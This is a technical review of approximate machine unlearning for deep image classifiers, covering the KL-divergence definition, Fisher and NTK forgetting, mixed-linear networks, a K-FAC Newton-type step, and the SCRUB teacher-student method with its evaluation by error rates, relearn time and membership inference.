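# Approximate unlearning for deep networks: Fisher forgetting, NTK forgetting and SCRUB

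## What it means for a network to forget, and how forgetting is tested

Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The field began with classifiers, and image classifiers are still its standard test case. A developer trains a neural network to label images using an algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, its internal numbers, to reduce a loss, a score of how badly the predictions fit the correct labels. Deleting some of the image files afterward does not remove their influence, because training has already fitted the weights to them. The examples whose influence must be removed form the forget set, and the examples the model may keep using form the retain set.

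A developer can always make a network forget correctly by discarding it and training a new one from scratch on the retain set alone. Researchers call this exact unlearning, and the result is the retrained model. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues point out in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023) that repeating the whole training run for every new request is not viable in practice. Another exact method, described in Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny's *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), takes less computation. It splits the data into shards, trains a model on each, and retrains only the models whose shards contain the deleted examples, but the developer has to set this up before training. Approximate unlearning instead edits the weights of an ordinary trained network, and aims to get close to the retrained model with much less computation. The retrained model is therefore the usual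 standard of comparison, although some researchers dispute the choice.

Papers most often cite privacy law as the reason for making a network forget. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, says in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that people can request deletion of personal data that a company processed unlawfully. Regulators can order the company to erase part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself. In weighing such an order, they may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. France's regulator, CNIL, accepts in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* that erasing data from a model raises new difficulties, and that disproportionate complexity and cost can be taken into account. According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development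 under GDPR*, the French guidance lets companies retrain periodically, so that one run covers many requests. Developers may also want to remove data for reasons unrelated to privacy, such as mislabelled images, samples that an attacker planted, or data that is outdated or carries a harmful bias.

### A definition based on what an attacker can compute

The definition behind the methods in this report comes from *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019). It assumes an attacker who has the network's weights and wants to learn about the forget set. The attacker may compute any function of the weights, called a readout function, such as the error on an image, the confidence of a prediction, or the time the network needs to learn something new. Only information beyond what the retain set provides should count, because some facts about the forget set can be inferred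 without a model. For example, if the retain set consists of faces, the forgotten images probably show two eyes. Forgetting succeeds when the readout looks the same whether or not the forget set was in the training data.

To make "looks the same" precise, they compare probability distributions. Training depends on a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples, so training repeatedly on the same data yields a spread of possible weights. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution $p$ lies from another, $q$:

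$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over samples from $p$, of the logarithm of how much more probable each sample is under $p$ than under $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. At 0.5 nats, a sample from $p$ is typically about 1.65 times as probable under $p$ as under $q$.

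Write $D$ for the full dataset, $D_r$ for the retain set, $w$ for the trained weights and $S(w)$ for the weights after unlearning, which Golatkar and colleagues call scrubbing. Scrubbing is optimal for a readout function $f$ if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(f(S(w))\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(f(S_0(w))\mid D_r)\big)=0$$

The second distribution describes the retrained model after its own treatment, $S_0$. Scrubbing often adds noise, so a fair comparison has to let $S_0$ add noise to the retrained model too. $S_0$ must not use the forget set. Otherwise, one could leave the original network untouched and have $S_0$ train a fresh network on all of $D$, and the divergence would be zero even though nothing had been forgotten.

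Nobody knows in advance which readout function an attacker will apply to the weights. But applying a function to the weights cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions, so an upper bound on $\mathrm{KL}(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r))$ also holds for the output of every readout function. It is therefore enough to make this divergence small.

Unlearning is a weaker requirement than differential privacy, which limits in advance what a model can reveal about any training example. Unlearning only has to remove the influence of a chosen set of examples, after training. *SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a formal definition of unlearning that borrows the form of differential privacy. For any region of weight space, the probabilities that the unlearned and the retrained weights fall there may differ by at most a factor $e^{\epsilon}$ plus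 a small constant $\zeta$. Setting both $\epsilon$ and $\zeta$ to zero gives exact unlearning.

There is an easy way to satisfy the 2019 definition. Add Gaussian noise to every weight and keep increasing it. Eventually the noise drowns any difference between the original and the retrained network, the divergence goes to zero, and so does the network's usefulness. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise a sum, which they call the Forgetting Lagrangian:

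$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_r(S(w))\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(S(w)\mid D)\,\big\|\,P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\big)$$

The first term is the expected loss on the retain set, $L_r$, after scrubbing. The second is the information still available to an attacker, weighted by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ leads to more forgetting but also more damage to the network.

### The Newton step, and why it needs noise

Noise is a blunt tool if the original weights are far from the retrained ones. It is better to move them closer first. Suppose that the retain loss is quadratic, with its minimum at $w^*$ and with curvature $B$ (the matrix of second derivatives, also called the Hessian):

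$$L_r(w)=L_r(w^*)+\tfrac12(w-w^*)^{T}B\,(w-w^*)$$

Its gradient is $\nabla L_r(w)=B(w-w^*)$. If $B$ is invertible, solving for the minimum gives

$$w^*=w-B^{-1}\nabla L_r(w)$$

This is the Newton step, a single update that takes the original weights to where full retraining on the retain set would have ended.

Take a model with a single weight, $w$, as an example. Fitting $w$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 by minimising half the sum of squared differences gives the mean, 4. To forget the 10, we take a Newton step on the retain loss, which covers only 1, 2 and 3. At $w=4$ the gradient of this loss is $(4-1)+(4-2)+(4-3)=6$, and its curvature is 3, one for each remaining point. The step moves the weight to $4-6/3=2$, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

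The developer can take the same step without access to the retain set. At the minimum of the full loss the total gradient is zero, so the retain gradient is the forget gradient with its sign reversed. The forgotten point, 10, contributes $4-10=-6$, so the retain gradient is 6. If the developer saved the full curvature, 4, at the end of training, subtracting the forgotten point's curvature, 1, gives the required 3. Golatkar and colleagues recommend saving the full curvature if the retained data will no longer be available.

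For squared-error loss on a model that is linear in its weights, as here, the step is exact. A deep network's loss is not quadratic, and training usually stops before it reaches a minimum, so the step misses. Noise has to cover what is left. Suppose that scrubbing moves the weights to $h(w)$ and then adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma$, that the retrained weights $w'$ receive noise of the same kind, and that both runs used the same seed. Then

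$$\mathrm{KL}\le\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h(w)-w')^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(h(w)-w')\big]$$

where the average runs over seeds. With a single weight this is half the squared miss divided by the variance of the noise. If the step in the example had landed on 2.1, a miss of 0.1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would leave an attacker at most 0.5 nats. A standard deviation of 0.5 cuts that to 0.02 nats.

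Noise raises the retain loss on average by half the curvature times the variance. The loss at the exact answer is 1, and the smaller noise adds 0.015 to it while the larger adds 0.375. For the same increase in loss, we can therefore add more noise in directions where the retain loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves sharply. Fisher forgetting, the first of the methods below, uses this fact.

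Golatkar and colleagues tested the theory on a logistic regression problem small enough for them to estimate the weight distributions. They made the model forget one of the two clusters that formed a class, using a version of the scrubbing step that accounts for early stopping and adds noise. Training 100 times with different seeds gave them good estimates of the weight distributions with and without that cluster. After scrubbing, the two distributions overlapped almost perfectly, with a divergence of less than 1 nat.

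For a deep network, nobody knows how far the unlearned model is from the retrained one without training the latter. Golatkar and colleagues did so, for a single seed, to compute their bound in the deep-network experiments. This is fine for research, but a company that could retrain would have no need to unlearn. Certified unlearning avoids this problem by proving a limit on the distance in advance and scaling the noise to that limit. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) and *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) both analyse this method, which takes a Newton step and then adds calibrated noise. Such proofs need assumptions about the loss that ordinary deep networks do not meet.

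### The assumption of stability

All of this works best if the original weights are already close to the retrained ones. Golatkar and colleagues assume that the forget set is a small part of the data and that training is stable, meaning that with a fixed seed, a small change in the data changes the final weights only slightly.

How far the weights move depends on which data is removed. Dropping the 10 moved the fitted mean by 2, but dropping the 3 would have moved it by only 1/3, because the other points predict a 3 much better than a 10. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) proves a general version of this for models with a suitably convex regulariser (a penalty on large weights). If the unlearned model predicts the removed data well, the solutions with and without that data are close together.

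Deep networks have no such guarantee. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, changed the copy slightly, and went on training both with identical randomness. Changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks to different minima early in training, but not later. They perturbed weights rather than data, but one perturbation imitates an extra training step on a batch of examples, which is close to what adding or removing data does. Networks already trained on another task were orders of magnitude more stable than freshly initialised ones, though by how much varied greatly between tasks.

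Golatkar and colleagues relied on that kind of pre-training. Along the straight line between their original and retrained networks, the retain loss was convex and almost flat, as the theory requires. The drawback is that their bound does not cover the pre-training data, so it does not protect a person whose photograph was in that data.

### The basic tests

Since no one can try every readout function, papers report a few. The simplest are the forget error, the retain error and the test error, each the share of wrong predictions on the corresponding set. Retain and test error should stay low. Forget error should match the retrained model's, which is often far from 100%.

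The 2019 experiments show why. Golatkar and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Lacuna-10, a set of faces of ten celebrities. These are the errors of a small convolutional network before unlearning and after retraining:

| Forget set | Original model, forget error | Retrained model, forget error | Retrained model, test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
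| 100 CIFAR-10 images of one class | 0% | 19.3% | 14.6% |
| 100 Lacuna-10 images of one person | 0% | 15.3% | 10.3% |
| A whole CIFAR-10 class | 0% | 100% | 21.1% |
| One whole Lacuna-10 identity | 0% | 100% | 18.4% |

In selective unlearning, where only some examples of a class are removed, the retrained model still learns the class from the remaining images, so it classifies most of the forgotten ones correctly, much as it does new images. It misclassifies all the forgotten images only in class unlearning, where every example of the class is removed and the model never sees the label in training.

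It is easy to make a network match the retrained model's error on the forget set without making it forget the data. In class unlearning, deleting the part of the final layer that produces the unwanted class gives the correct 100% error but leaves every earlier layer unchanged. Fine-tuning the network to increase its loss on the forget set and training it on random labels for those images both came close to the retrained model's forget error for whole classes.

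Relearn time exposes such shortcuts. The tester keeps training the unlearned network with the forget set included, and counts the epochs (passes through the data) until the loss on the forget set falls below a threshold. In the 2019 tests, networks produced by these shortcuts recovered the forgotten images very quickly, a sign that the information was still in the weights. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) still uses a form of this test. It trains on the forget set for 100 epochs and adds up the error after each, so that the score reflects the whole course of relearning. Zhang and colleagues argue that forgetting should always be judged partly by how easily a model relearns, since a model can pass every test in its current state and still be close to one that remembers.

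A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. In *Forgetting Outside the Box* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2020), the attacker measures the entropy of the network's output, which is how evenly it spreads probability over the classes. A simple classifier learns to separate retain examples from test examples by entropy, and the tester then measures the fraction of forget examples it labels as training data. This fraction should match the one for the retrained model. Kurmanji and colleagues describe a similar basic attack that separates forget examples from test examples by their loss, where 50% accuracy is equivalent to guessing. With a ResNet, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 and a forget set drawn from part of a class, the attack reached 65.3% on the original model and 54.0% on the retrained one, so even exact unlearning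 does not score exactly 50%.

Unlearning can also go too far. When Golatkar and colleagues trained on random labels, the network's output on the forgotten images became almost uniform, close to pure guessing. A retrained model is less confident on those images than on its training data, but still much more confident than this. An attacker could therefore pick out the forgotten images by the network's unusually poor performance on them. Golatkar and colleagues call this the Streisand effect, because trying to hide the images draws attention to them. An unusually high forget error can also give an example away, as can an attack score far below the retrained model's.

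*Learning with Unlearning* (2026) notes that an attack that does no better than chance does not by itself prove that unlearning worked. A stronger attack that models each example separately may succeed where a basic one fails. Matching error rates can also hide differences between models. If two models each get 15 of 100 forgotten images wrong but have no mistakes in common, their forget errors match even though exactly one of them is right on 30 of the images. *Designing to Forget* (2026) raises this objection and compares the models' predictions one by one. *SUPREME* (2026), a framework for testing image unlearning, also measures agreement between predictions and the distance between outputs, in addition to the older measures of differences in accuracy and attack success.

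## 2019–2021: Fisher noise, the neural tangent kernel and linearised networks

The Newton step is simple with one weight, but in a deep network the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. For a network with a million weights, which is small by current standards, the matrix has a trillion entries. It may also have no inverse, and the gradient used in the step is almost zero if the network already fits its training data. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto tried three ways around these problems. They first dropped the step and kept only the noise. Next they derived a different step for networks with more weights than training examples. Finally, with colleagues at Amazon, they changed the network so that the Newton step would be exact.

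### Fisher forgetting

In 2019, Golatkar and colleagues replaced the curvature of the retain loss with the Fisher information matrix:

$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[g\,g^T\big],\qquad g=\nabla_w\log p_w(y|x)$$

To estimate the Fisher information matrix $F$, we take a retained image $x$, draw a label $y$ from the network's predicted probabilities, and compute the gradient $g$ of that label's log-probability with respect to the weights. Averaging $gg^\top$ over many such images gives $F$. A weight that barely affects the predictions has a diagonal entry near zero. $F$ is never negative in any direction, whereas the true curvature of the loss can be. For logistic regression, the two are equal.

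$F$ is as large as the matrix it replaces, so they kept only its diagonal, which has one number per weight. This ignores how weights act together. Suppose that 100 weights affect the output only through their sum, that the sum is too high by 1, and that the loss is half the squared error. Each weight then has a gradient of 1 and a curvature of 1, so a Newton step based on the diagonal lowers every weight by 1 and the sum by 100. In their experiments, the diagonal was too crude for the Newton step but good enough for deciding where to put noise, so they skipped the step and only added noise.

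The Forgetting Lagrangian determines how much noise each weight should get. Suppose a weight typically lies a distance $\sigma_h$ from its retrained value. Noise with variance $s$ raises the retain loss by $\tfrac12Fs$ and leaves an attacker at most $\tfrac12\sigma_h^2/s$ nats. Minimising $\tfrac12Fs+\tfrac12\lambda\sigma_h^2/s$ gives $s=\sigma_h\sqrt{\lambda/F}$, and for the whole network

$$S(w)=w+(\lambda\sigma_h^2)^{1/4}F^{-1/4}\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim N(0,I)$$

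The noise covariance is proportional to $F^{-1/2}$, so a weight whose Fisher value is 100 times smaller gets 10 times the variance. In practice, Golatkar and colleagues got better results by scaling the noise itself by $F^{-1/2}$, which gives the same weight 100 times the variance. They also tested variational forgetting, which uses optimisation to add as much noise as possible in every direction while keeping the rise in retain loss small.

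The noise falls mainly on weights that the retain set does not need. Two networks trained on handwritten digits from the same seed, one with 5s and one without, had some filters in common, while others had specialised in 5s. Scrubbing destroyed the specialised filters. But since the method does not move the weights towards those of the retrained network, the noise has to cover the whole distance between the two sets of weights.

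For the main tests they used a small All-CNN, a network built from convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 and on a face dataset that they made themselves. Lacuna-10 and Lacuna-100, named after the memory-erasing company in the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, hold pictures of 10 and 100 celebrities, with no overlap. Each celebrity has at least 500 images, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. They pre-trained on Lacuna-100 or CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on the matching ten-class set. The table gives averages over three seeds for Fisher forgetting, with the retrained model's error in parentheses:

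| Forget set | Forget error | Test error | Retain error | Bound on remaining information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 CIFAR-10 images | 23.3% (19.3%) | 19.8% (14.6%) | 8.0% (0%) | 33,400 nats |
| 100 Lacuna-10 images | 8.0% (15.3%) | 14.5% (10.3%) | 4.8% (0%) | 3,300 nats |
| A CIFAR-10 class | 100% (100%) | 23.7% (21.1%) | 2.6% (0%) | 458,100 nats |
| A Lacuna-10 identity | 100% (100%) | 21.0% (18.4%) | 3.3% (0%) | 13,200 nats |

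For 100 CIFAR-10 images, the forget error came close to the target, but test accuracy fell by 5 points and the network misclassified 8% of the retained images. The match was also unreliable. With a ResNet-18 on the same task, forget error was 16.0%, compared with 25.2% for retraining. On Lacuna-10, the scrubbed network still did better on the forgotten faces than on new ones, while the retrained model did worse on the forgotten faces.

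Relearn times were more encouraging. They were longer after Fisher or variational forgetting than after the simple baselines, and closer to the time a retrained model needed. So the noise had removed something that the baselines left in the weights.

The bound gives little indication of how much information the method removed. The answer to a yes/no question, such as whether a given photograph was in the training data, carries at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats. Answers for all 100 forgotten images would therefore carry at most 69 nats, and the CIFAR-10 bound of 33,400 nats is about 480 times that. The true leak may be far smaller, but the bound cannot rule out that an attacker could identify every forgotten image. Golatkar and colleagues acknowledged that their framework assumes a worst-case attacker, who knows the whole training procedure and can simulate every possible training run. They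 suggested studying more realistic readout functions.

### NTK forgetting

In 2020, Golatkar and colleagues brought back the step. They started from the observation that fine-tuning moves a pre-trained network's weights only slightly. Near the pre-trained weights $w_0$, a straight-line approximation may describe the outputs well enough:

$$f_w(x)\approx f_0(x)+\nabla f_0(x)\,(w-w_0)$$

Here $f_0$ is the pre-trained network, and $\nabla f_0(x)$ contains the gradients of its outputs with respect to the weights. The approximation is linear in the weights but not in the image. With squared-error loss, we can then write down where training ends:

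$$w_D=w_0+\nabla f_0(D)^T\,\Theta^{-1}\big(Y-f_0(D)\big),\qquad \Theta=\nabla f_0(D)\,\nabla f_0(D)^T$$

$Y$ contains the labels, and $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix of inner products between the output gradients of the training examples. If there are more weights than outputs to fit, many weight settings fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent reaches the one closest to $w_0$. Replacing $D$ with $D_r$ gives the end point of retraining, and the required step is the difference between the two end points.

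A model with two weights shows why the Newton step cannot find the retrained weights. Let the output be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, with both weights starting at 0. The retained example has input (1, 0) and target 1, and the example to forget has input (1, 1) and target 3. Training on both gives weights (1, 2). Training on the retained example alone changes only the first weight and gives (1, 0). At (1, 2), the model fits the retained example perfectly, so the gradient of the retain loss is zero. The retain loss is also flat along the second weight, so its Hessian has no inverse. The Newton step therefore leaves the model at (1, 2), where it predicts 3 for the forgotten input, while a retrained model would predict 1.

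NTK forgetting instead removes what only the forget set could have put there. The forgotten example's gradient is (1, 1) and the retained one's is (1, 0). Subtracting the part of the first that lies along the second leaves (0, 1), a direction in which we can move without changing the retained prediction. To get from a prediction of 3 to one of 1, we move 2 units back along it, which gives the retrained answer, (1, 0). In general,

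$$h(w)=w-P\,\nabla f_0(D_f)^T M\,\big(Y_f-\hat Y_f\big)$$

$P$ removes every component along a retain gradient. $\hat Y_f=f_0(D_f)+\Theta_{rf}^T\Theta_{rr}^{-1}(Y_r-f_0(D_r))$ is what the retrained linear model would predict for the forget set, and $M=(\Theta_{ff}-\Theta_{rf}^T\Theta_{rr}^{-1}\Theta_{rf})^{-1}$ sets the length of the move. The subscripts $r$ and $f$ mark the kernel blocks for the retain and forget sets. The formula that Golatkar and colleagues printed has two signs different because of slips in the derivation in their supplement. It would move the example to (1, 6).

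NTK forgetting needs some corrections because real networks are not linear. Its weight penalty pulls towards the pre-trained values instead of zero, which keeps the network where the linear approximation holds. The linear model predicts the direction of training well but usually underestimates the distance, so the method lengthens the step. It then adds Fisher noise to cover the remaining error.

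The experiments used small training sets of 500 images, 100 from each of five classes of CIFAR-10 or Lacuna-10, and the forget set was 25 images of one class. With both an All-CNN and a ResNet-18, NTK forgetting fell within the retrained model's range on the three error rates, relearn time and the entropy-based membership attack. To achieve the same amount of forgetting, Fisher forgetting had to add so much noise that it damaged performance on retained and new images. These results favour the NTK step over noise alone, but they are a coarse check of how well it matches retraining, because each of the 25 forgotten images changes the forget error by 4 percentage points.

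Golatkar and colleagues said the method's main limitation was the amount of computation it required, and described the method as "not yet scalable to production level". The retain set's kernel has a row and a column for every combination of image and class. With 475 retained images and five classes, the kernel has $2375^2$ entries, about 5.6 million. With 50,000 images and ten classes, it would have 250 billion, which would take up a terabyte at four bytes each.

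The same work introduced a bound for a black-box attacker, who can query the network but cannot see its weights. The bound compares the outputs of the scrubbed and retrained networks on the queried images, so weight differences that do not affect the outputs contribute little to it. At the same test error, the bound for one query was orders of magnitude smaller than the bound for the weights.

Later theory supports the diagnosis behind NTK forgetting. In *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025) proved that once a model fits all its training data exactly, any update built from loss gradients does nothing except add noise, including Newton steps and updates that raise the loss on the forget set. The theorem assumes a loss that is lowest at an exact fit. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, always leaves a small gradient, so in practice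 such updates are small but not zero.

Block and colleagues also use a projection, choosing the change that makes the weights smallest among those that leave the retained outputs fixed to first order. This method needs no access to the forgotten example, and it again gives (1, 0) in the two-weight case. They tested it on a shallow network that had learned a sine curve from data containing false points. After 100 epochs of unlearning, the network's largest deviation from the curve was 1.07 (the median of 20 trials), compared with 1.67 for the next best method. To save computation, they enforce the constraint on only a few examples from each batch. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) similarly makes its updates orthogonal to the gradients of a small retain set, because using all the retained data would require too much computation.

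### Mixed-linear forgetting

NTK forgetting uses a linear model to predict how a non-linear network would have trained. Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Privacy Forgetting in Deep Networks*, removed the mismatch by training the linear model itself. Their network has two sets of weights:

$$f(x)=f_{w_c}(x)+\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,w_u$$

The core weights $w_c$ come from ordinary training on core data, which nobody will ask to delete, and then stay fixed. The user weights $w_u$ are trained on the remaining data and hold all the information about it. The output is linear in $w_u$, so squared-error loss plus a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|w_u\|^2$ is exactly quadratic, and the Newton step gives the same user weights as retraining.

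The penalty also solves the problem of flat directions. In the two-weight example, it gives the second weight a gradient of $\mu w_2$ and a curvature of $\mu$. The Newton step subtracts the gradient divided by the curvature, which is $w_2$, so it takes this weight to 0 however small $\mu$ is.

The curvature matrix $H$ is still too large to store or invert. The step, $H^{-1}g$ for a retain gradient $g$, is however also the vector $v$ that minimises

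$$\tfrac12v^THv-g^Tv$$

so Golatkar and colleagues found it with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the algorithm that trains ordinary networks. Each update needs only the product $\nabla f_{w_c}(x)\,v$, which a modified pass through the network computes at about twice the usual cost. SGD stops slightly short of the minimum, and a little noise covers the rest.

This method was the first of the three to run on a large image network, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs. Simply linearising the network gave results only slightly better than training a new final layer. After its activation functions were replaced with a variant better suited to linear models, its accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary fine-tuning on six datasets, including photographs of birds, dogs and aircraft. According to the appendix, only the final layers were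 linearised.

They then removed 10% of the training data in ten successive requests of 1% each. Each request took two or three passes over the data, or four for some datasets, compared with 50 for retraining. Only the user weights were retrained in this comparison, since the core weights never change. The resulting model was indistinguishable from a retrained one on error rates, membership attacks and relearn time, while Fisher noise failed, most clearly on relearn time. They also proved a bound on the remaining information that does not grow with the number of requests. If all the users want their data deleted, the developer can set the user weights $w_u$ to zero.

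Even simple fine-tuning on the retain set makes a mixed-linear network forget, because the loss has only one minimum and training on the retained data leads there from any starting point. Fine-tuning is less efficient than the Newton step, however. In the 2019 tests, an ordinary network fine-tuned the same way still had 0% error on the 100 images it was supposed to forget.

The method needs core data that never has to be forgotten, and it works better when that data resembles the users' data. Adding 30% of the aircraft images to the core data improved both accuracy and forgetting, but those images could then no longer be deleted on request. The penalty must also be strong. When $\mu$ is small, the exact step is still correct, but SGD moves very slowly along the nearly flat directions and stops further from the answer. A larger $\mu$ improves forgetting but lowers accuracy. Golatkar and colleagues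 acknowledged that removing information directly and efficiently from ordinary non-convex networks "still remains an unsolved problem at large".

### Larger models

Researchers still use all three methods. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) includes Fisher and NTK forgetting among its 11 baselines. *Towards Source-Free Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a mixed-linear network to apply its own method to neural networks. That method works without the retained data.

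Linearised models also allow forgetting by subtraction. *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal* (2023) trains 50 linearised transformers on separate shards of the data and combines them to make predictions. To forget a shard, the developer subtracts its model, without further training. Dropping 25 of the 50 shards reduced accuracy by only 4.0%. As with mixed-linear forgetting, the developer has to choose this design before training.

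The strongest recent result replaces the diagonal curvature approximation that prevented the use of the Newton step in 2019. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer approximation called K-FAC, which Golatkar and colleagues had already mentioned as a better option. For each layer, K-FAC stores two small matrices, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and one describing the gradients at its outputs. Multiplied together, they approximate the curvature of the whole layer, including the interactions that a diagonal leaves out. The update raises the loss on the forget set while changing the outputs on the retain set as little as possible. Because the damping term is very small, the update changes the weights mostly in directions that barely affect the retained outputs, much like the projection in NTK forgetting.

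They tested it on a language model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors. The task was to forget a tenth of the authors. The score was the p-value of a test comparing the model with a retrained one, where values near 1 mean the test finds no difference. A single step scored 0.85. SimNPO, a strong method that uses only gradients, scored 0.02, and a method with diagonal curvature scored almost zero. In a separate comparison on a smaller model that varied only the curvature estimate, the diagonal again did much worse than K-FAC.

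That makes a Newton-type step practical in a large non-linear network, but not exact. McKinney and colleagues give no guarantee of forgetting, and some of the model's answers about the forgotten authors broke down into repeated names, which a retrained model would not produce. In another experiment, they suppressed a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, but 200 steps of fine-tuning on related text restored nearly all of it.

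## 2023: SCRUB and the teacher-student approach

Golatkar and colleagues designed Fisher and NTK forgetting to approximate the retrained model. In 2023, Kurmanji and colleagues argued that this is only sometimes the right aim, because what counts as forgetting depends on why the developer wants to forget. They distinguished three purposes. If the model learned a harmful bias or outdated information from the forget set, it should never reproduce that set's labels, so its forget error should be as high as possible. If the forget set contains mislabelled images, the model should stop confusing the classes involved, which can be measured by its errors on new images of those classes. Only privacy calls for a forget error no higher than the retrained model's, since an unusually high error can reveal that an image was forgotten.

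SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound) trains a copy of the network to give different outputs from the original on the forget set and the same outputs on the retain set. It does not assume that the retrained weights are close to the original ones, and it provides no bound on how much information about the forget set remains.

### Two objections to retraining as the standard

Kurmanji and colleagues cited two earlier papers that question whether closeness to a retrained model is a good test of forgetting.

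*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model can have the weights of a retrained model without having forgotten anything. SGD updates the weights using the average gradient over a batch of examples, and two different batches can have almost the same average. Suppose a developer has a log of every training step and is asked to make the model forget an image. The developer replaces each logged batch that contained the image with one that doesn't but gives nearly the same update, which the paper calls forging. The log now describes a training run that never used the image but ends at the weights the developer already has. If we define unlearning by the weights alone, the model has unlearned the image even though its weights haven't changed.

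They proved that for two separate datasets drawn from the same source, the chance that one can replace the other in this way approaches 1 as the batches grow. The average gradient of a large random batch barely varies, because its variance is inversely proportional to the batch size. They also forged individual training steps for a small network on handwritten digits, picking the best of many random batches of 1,000 images to reproduce updates to within a distance of about $10^{-6}$.

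This is a problem for an auditor who sees only the weights or the log. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a claim of unlearning must rest on an audit of the algorithm the developer ran. But forging does not show that ordinary retraining tends to end at the original weights. Each forged step starts from a saved checkpoint of the original run, so small errors never accumulate. The search also requires the original updates, which depend on the forgotten image. Such a run would not count as retraining under the 2019 definition, which requires a comparison procedure that does not use the forget set.

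*Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) raises the converse objection that a model can have forgotten without resembling the retrained one. A network with random weights contains no information about the forget set, yet it is far from any trained network. Retraining with different settings, such as another learning rate, can also produce a different model that is equally free of the forget set's influence. The paper also proves that even when two linear networks have almost identical weights and test errors, they can differ enormously in how easily altered inputs cause them to make errors and in how much their accuracy varies across groups.

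Goel and colleagues still define successful unlearning as producing a model indistinguishable from some model trained without the forget set. They object only to measuring the distance from one such model, and propose testing for a specific trace of the forget set instead. In their interclass confusion test, the tester swaps the labels of some training images between two classes, trains a model on the result, and then applies the unlearning method to the mislabelled images. The test catches shortcuts that easier tests miss. Retraining only the last layer of a 110-layer network was enough to pass a test of forgetting a whole class, but it left much of the confusion caused by the swapped labels in place.

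### How SCRUB works

SCRUB keeps the original network, with weights $w^o$, frozen as the teacher. A second network, the student, starts as an exact copy. For an image $x$, the distance between their predicted class probabilities is

$$d(x;w)=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{w^o}(x)\,\|\,p_w(x)\big)$$

Training changes the student's weights $w$ to reduce

$$\frac{\alpha}{N_r}\sum_{x\in D_r}d(x;w)+\frac{\gamma}{N_r}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_r}\ell\big(f_w(x),y\big)-\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x\in D_f}d(x;w)$$

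where $N_r$ and $N_f$ are the sizes of the retain and forget sets. The first term keeps the student's outputs close to the teacher's on the retain set. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the retained labels. The third has a minus sign, so it moves the student's outputs on the forget set away from the teacher's.

The third term has no lower bound. Suppose the teacher gives a forgotten image a 90% probability of being a cat and 10% of being a dog. If the student gives each 50%, $d$ is 0.37. If the student lowers the cat's probability to 10%, $d$ rises to 1.76, and at 1% it reaches 3.82. The loss therefore keeps falling after the student has stopped recognising the image, which pushes the student towards being confidently wrong. This is acceptable when the goal is to remove a bias, but it risks the Streisand effect when the goal is privacy.

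Reducing all three terms at once made the loss oscillate, because updates that help with one set of images interfere with the other. SCRUB therefore alternates:

1. It goes through the forget set once, increasing $d$ (a max epoch).
2. It goes through the retain set once, reducing the first two terms (a min epoch).
3. After a fixed number of such rounds, it can add further min epochs to repair damage to the retained data.

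The experiments used between 2 and 10 max epochs. The batch sizes determine how many updates each max or min epoch contains. When a ResNet had to forget 100 CIFAR-10 images, a max epoch took 7 updates and a min epoch took 624, so nearly all the computation went into preserving what the network should keep.

Kurmanji and colleagues tested these choices on the five-class datasets. With max epochs alone, errors on retained and new images rose along with the forget error. With too few max epochs, training on the retain set brought the forget error back down. Without the final min epochs, the network never combined a high forget error with low errors elsewhere. The cross-entropy term protected accuracy slightly but consistently, though it sometimes lowered the forget error. Results changed little when $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ varied between 0.1 and 3, but the learning rate had to fall during training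 to control the oscillations.

### Rewinding for privacy

For privacy, SCRUB has to stop at the right forget error, which the developer cannot know without retraining. A variant, SCRUB+R, estimates it from held-out images of the same kind as the forget set. If all the forgotten images show cats, the held-out images show cats too. The developer runs SCRUB to the end, saving a checkpoint after every epoch, and measures the final network's error on the held-out images. SCRUB+R then returns to the checkpoint whose forget error is closest to this held-out error.

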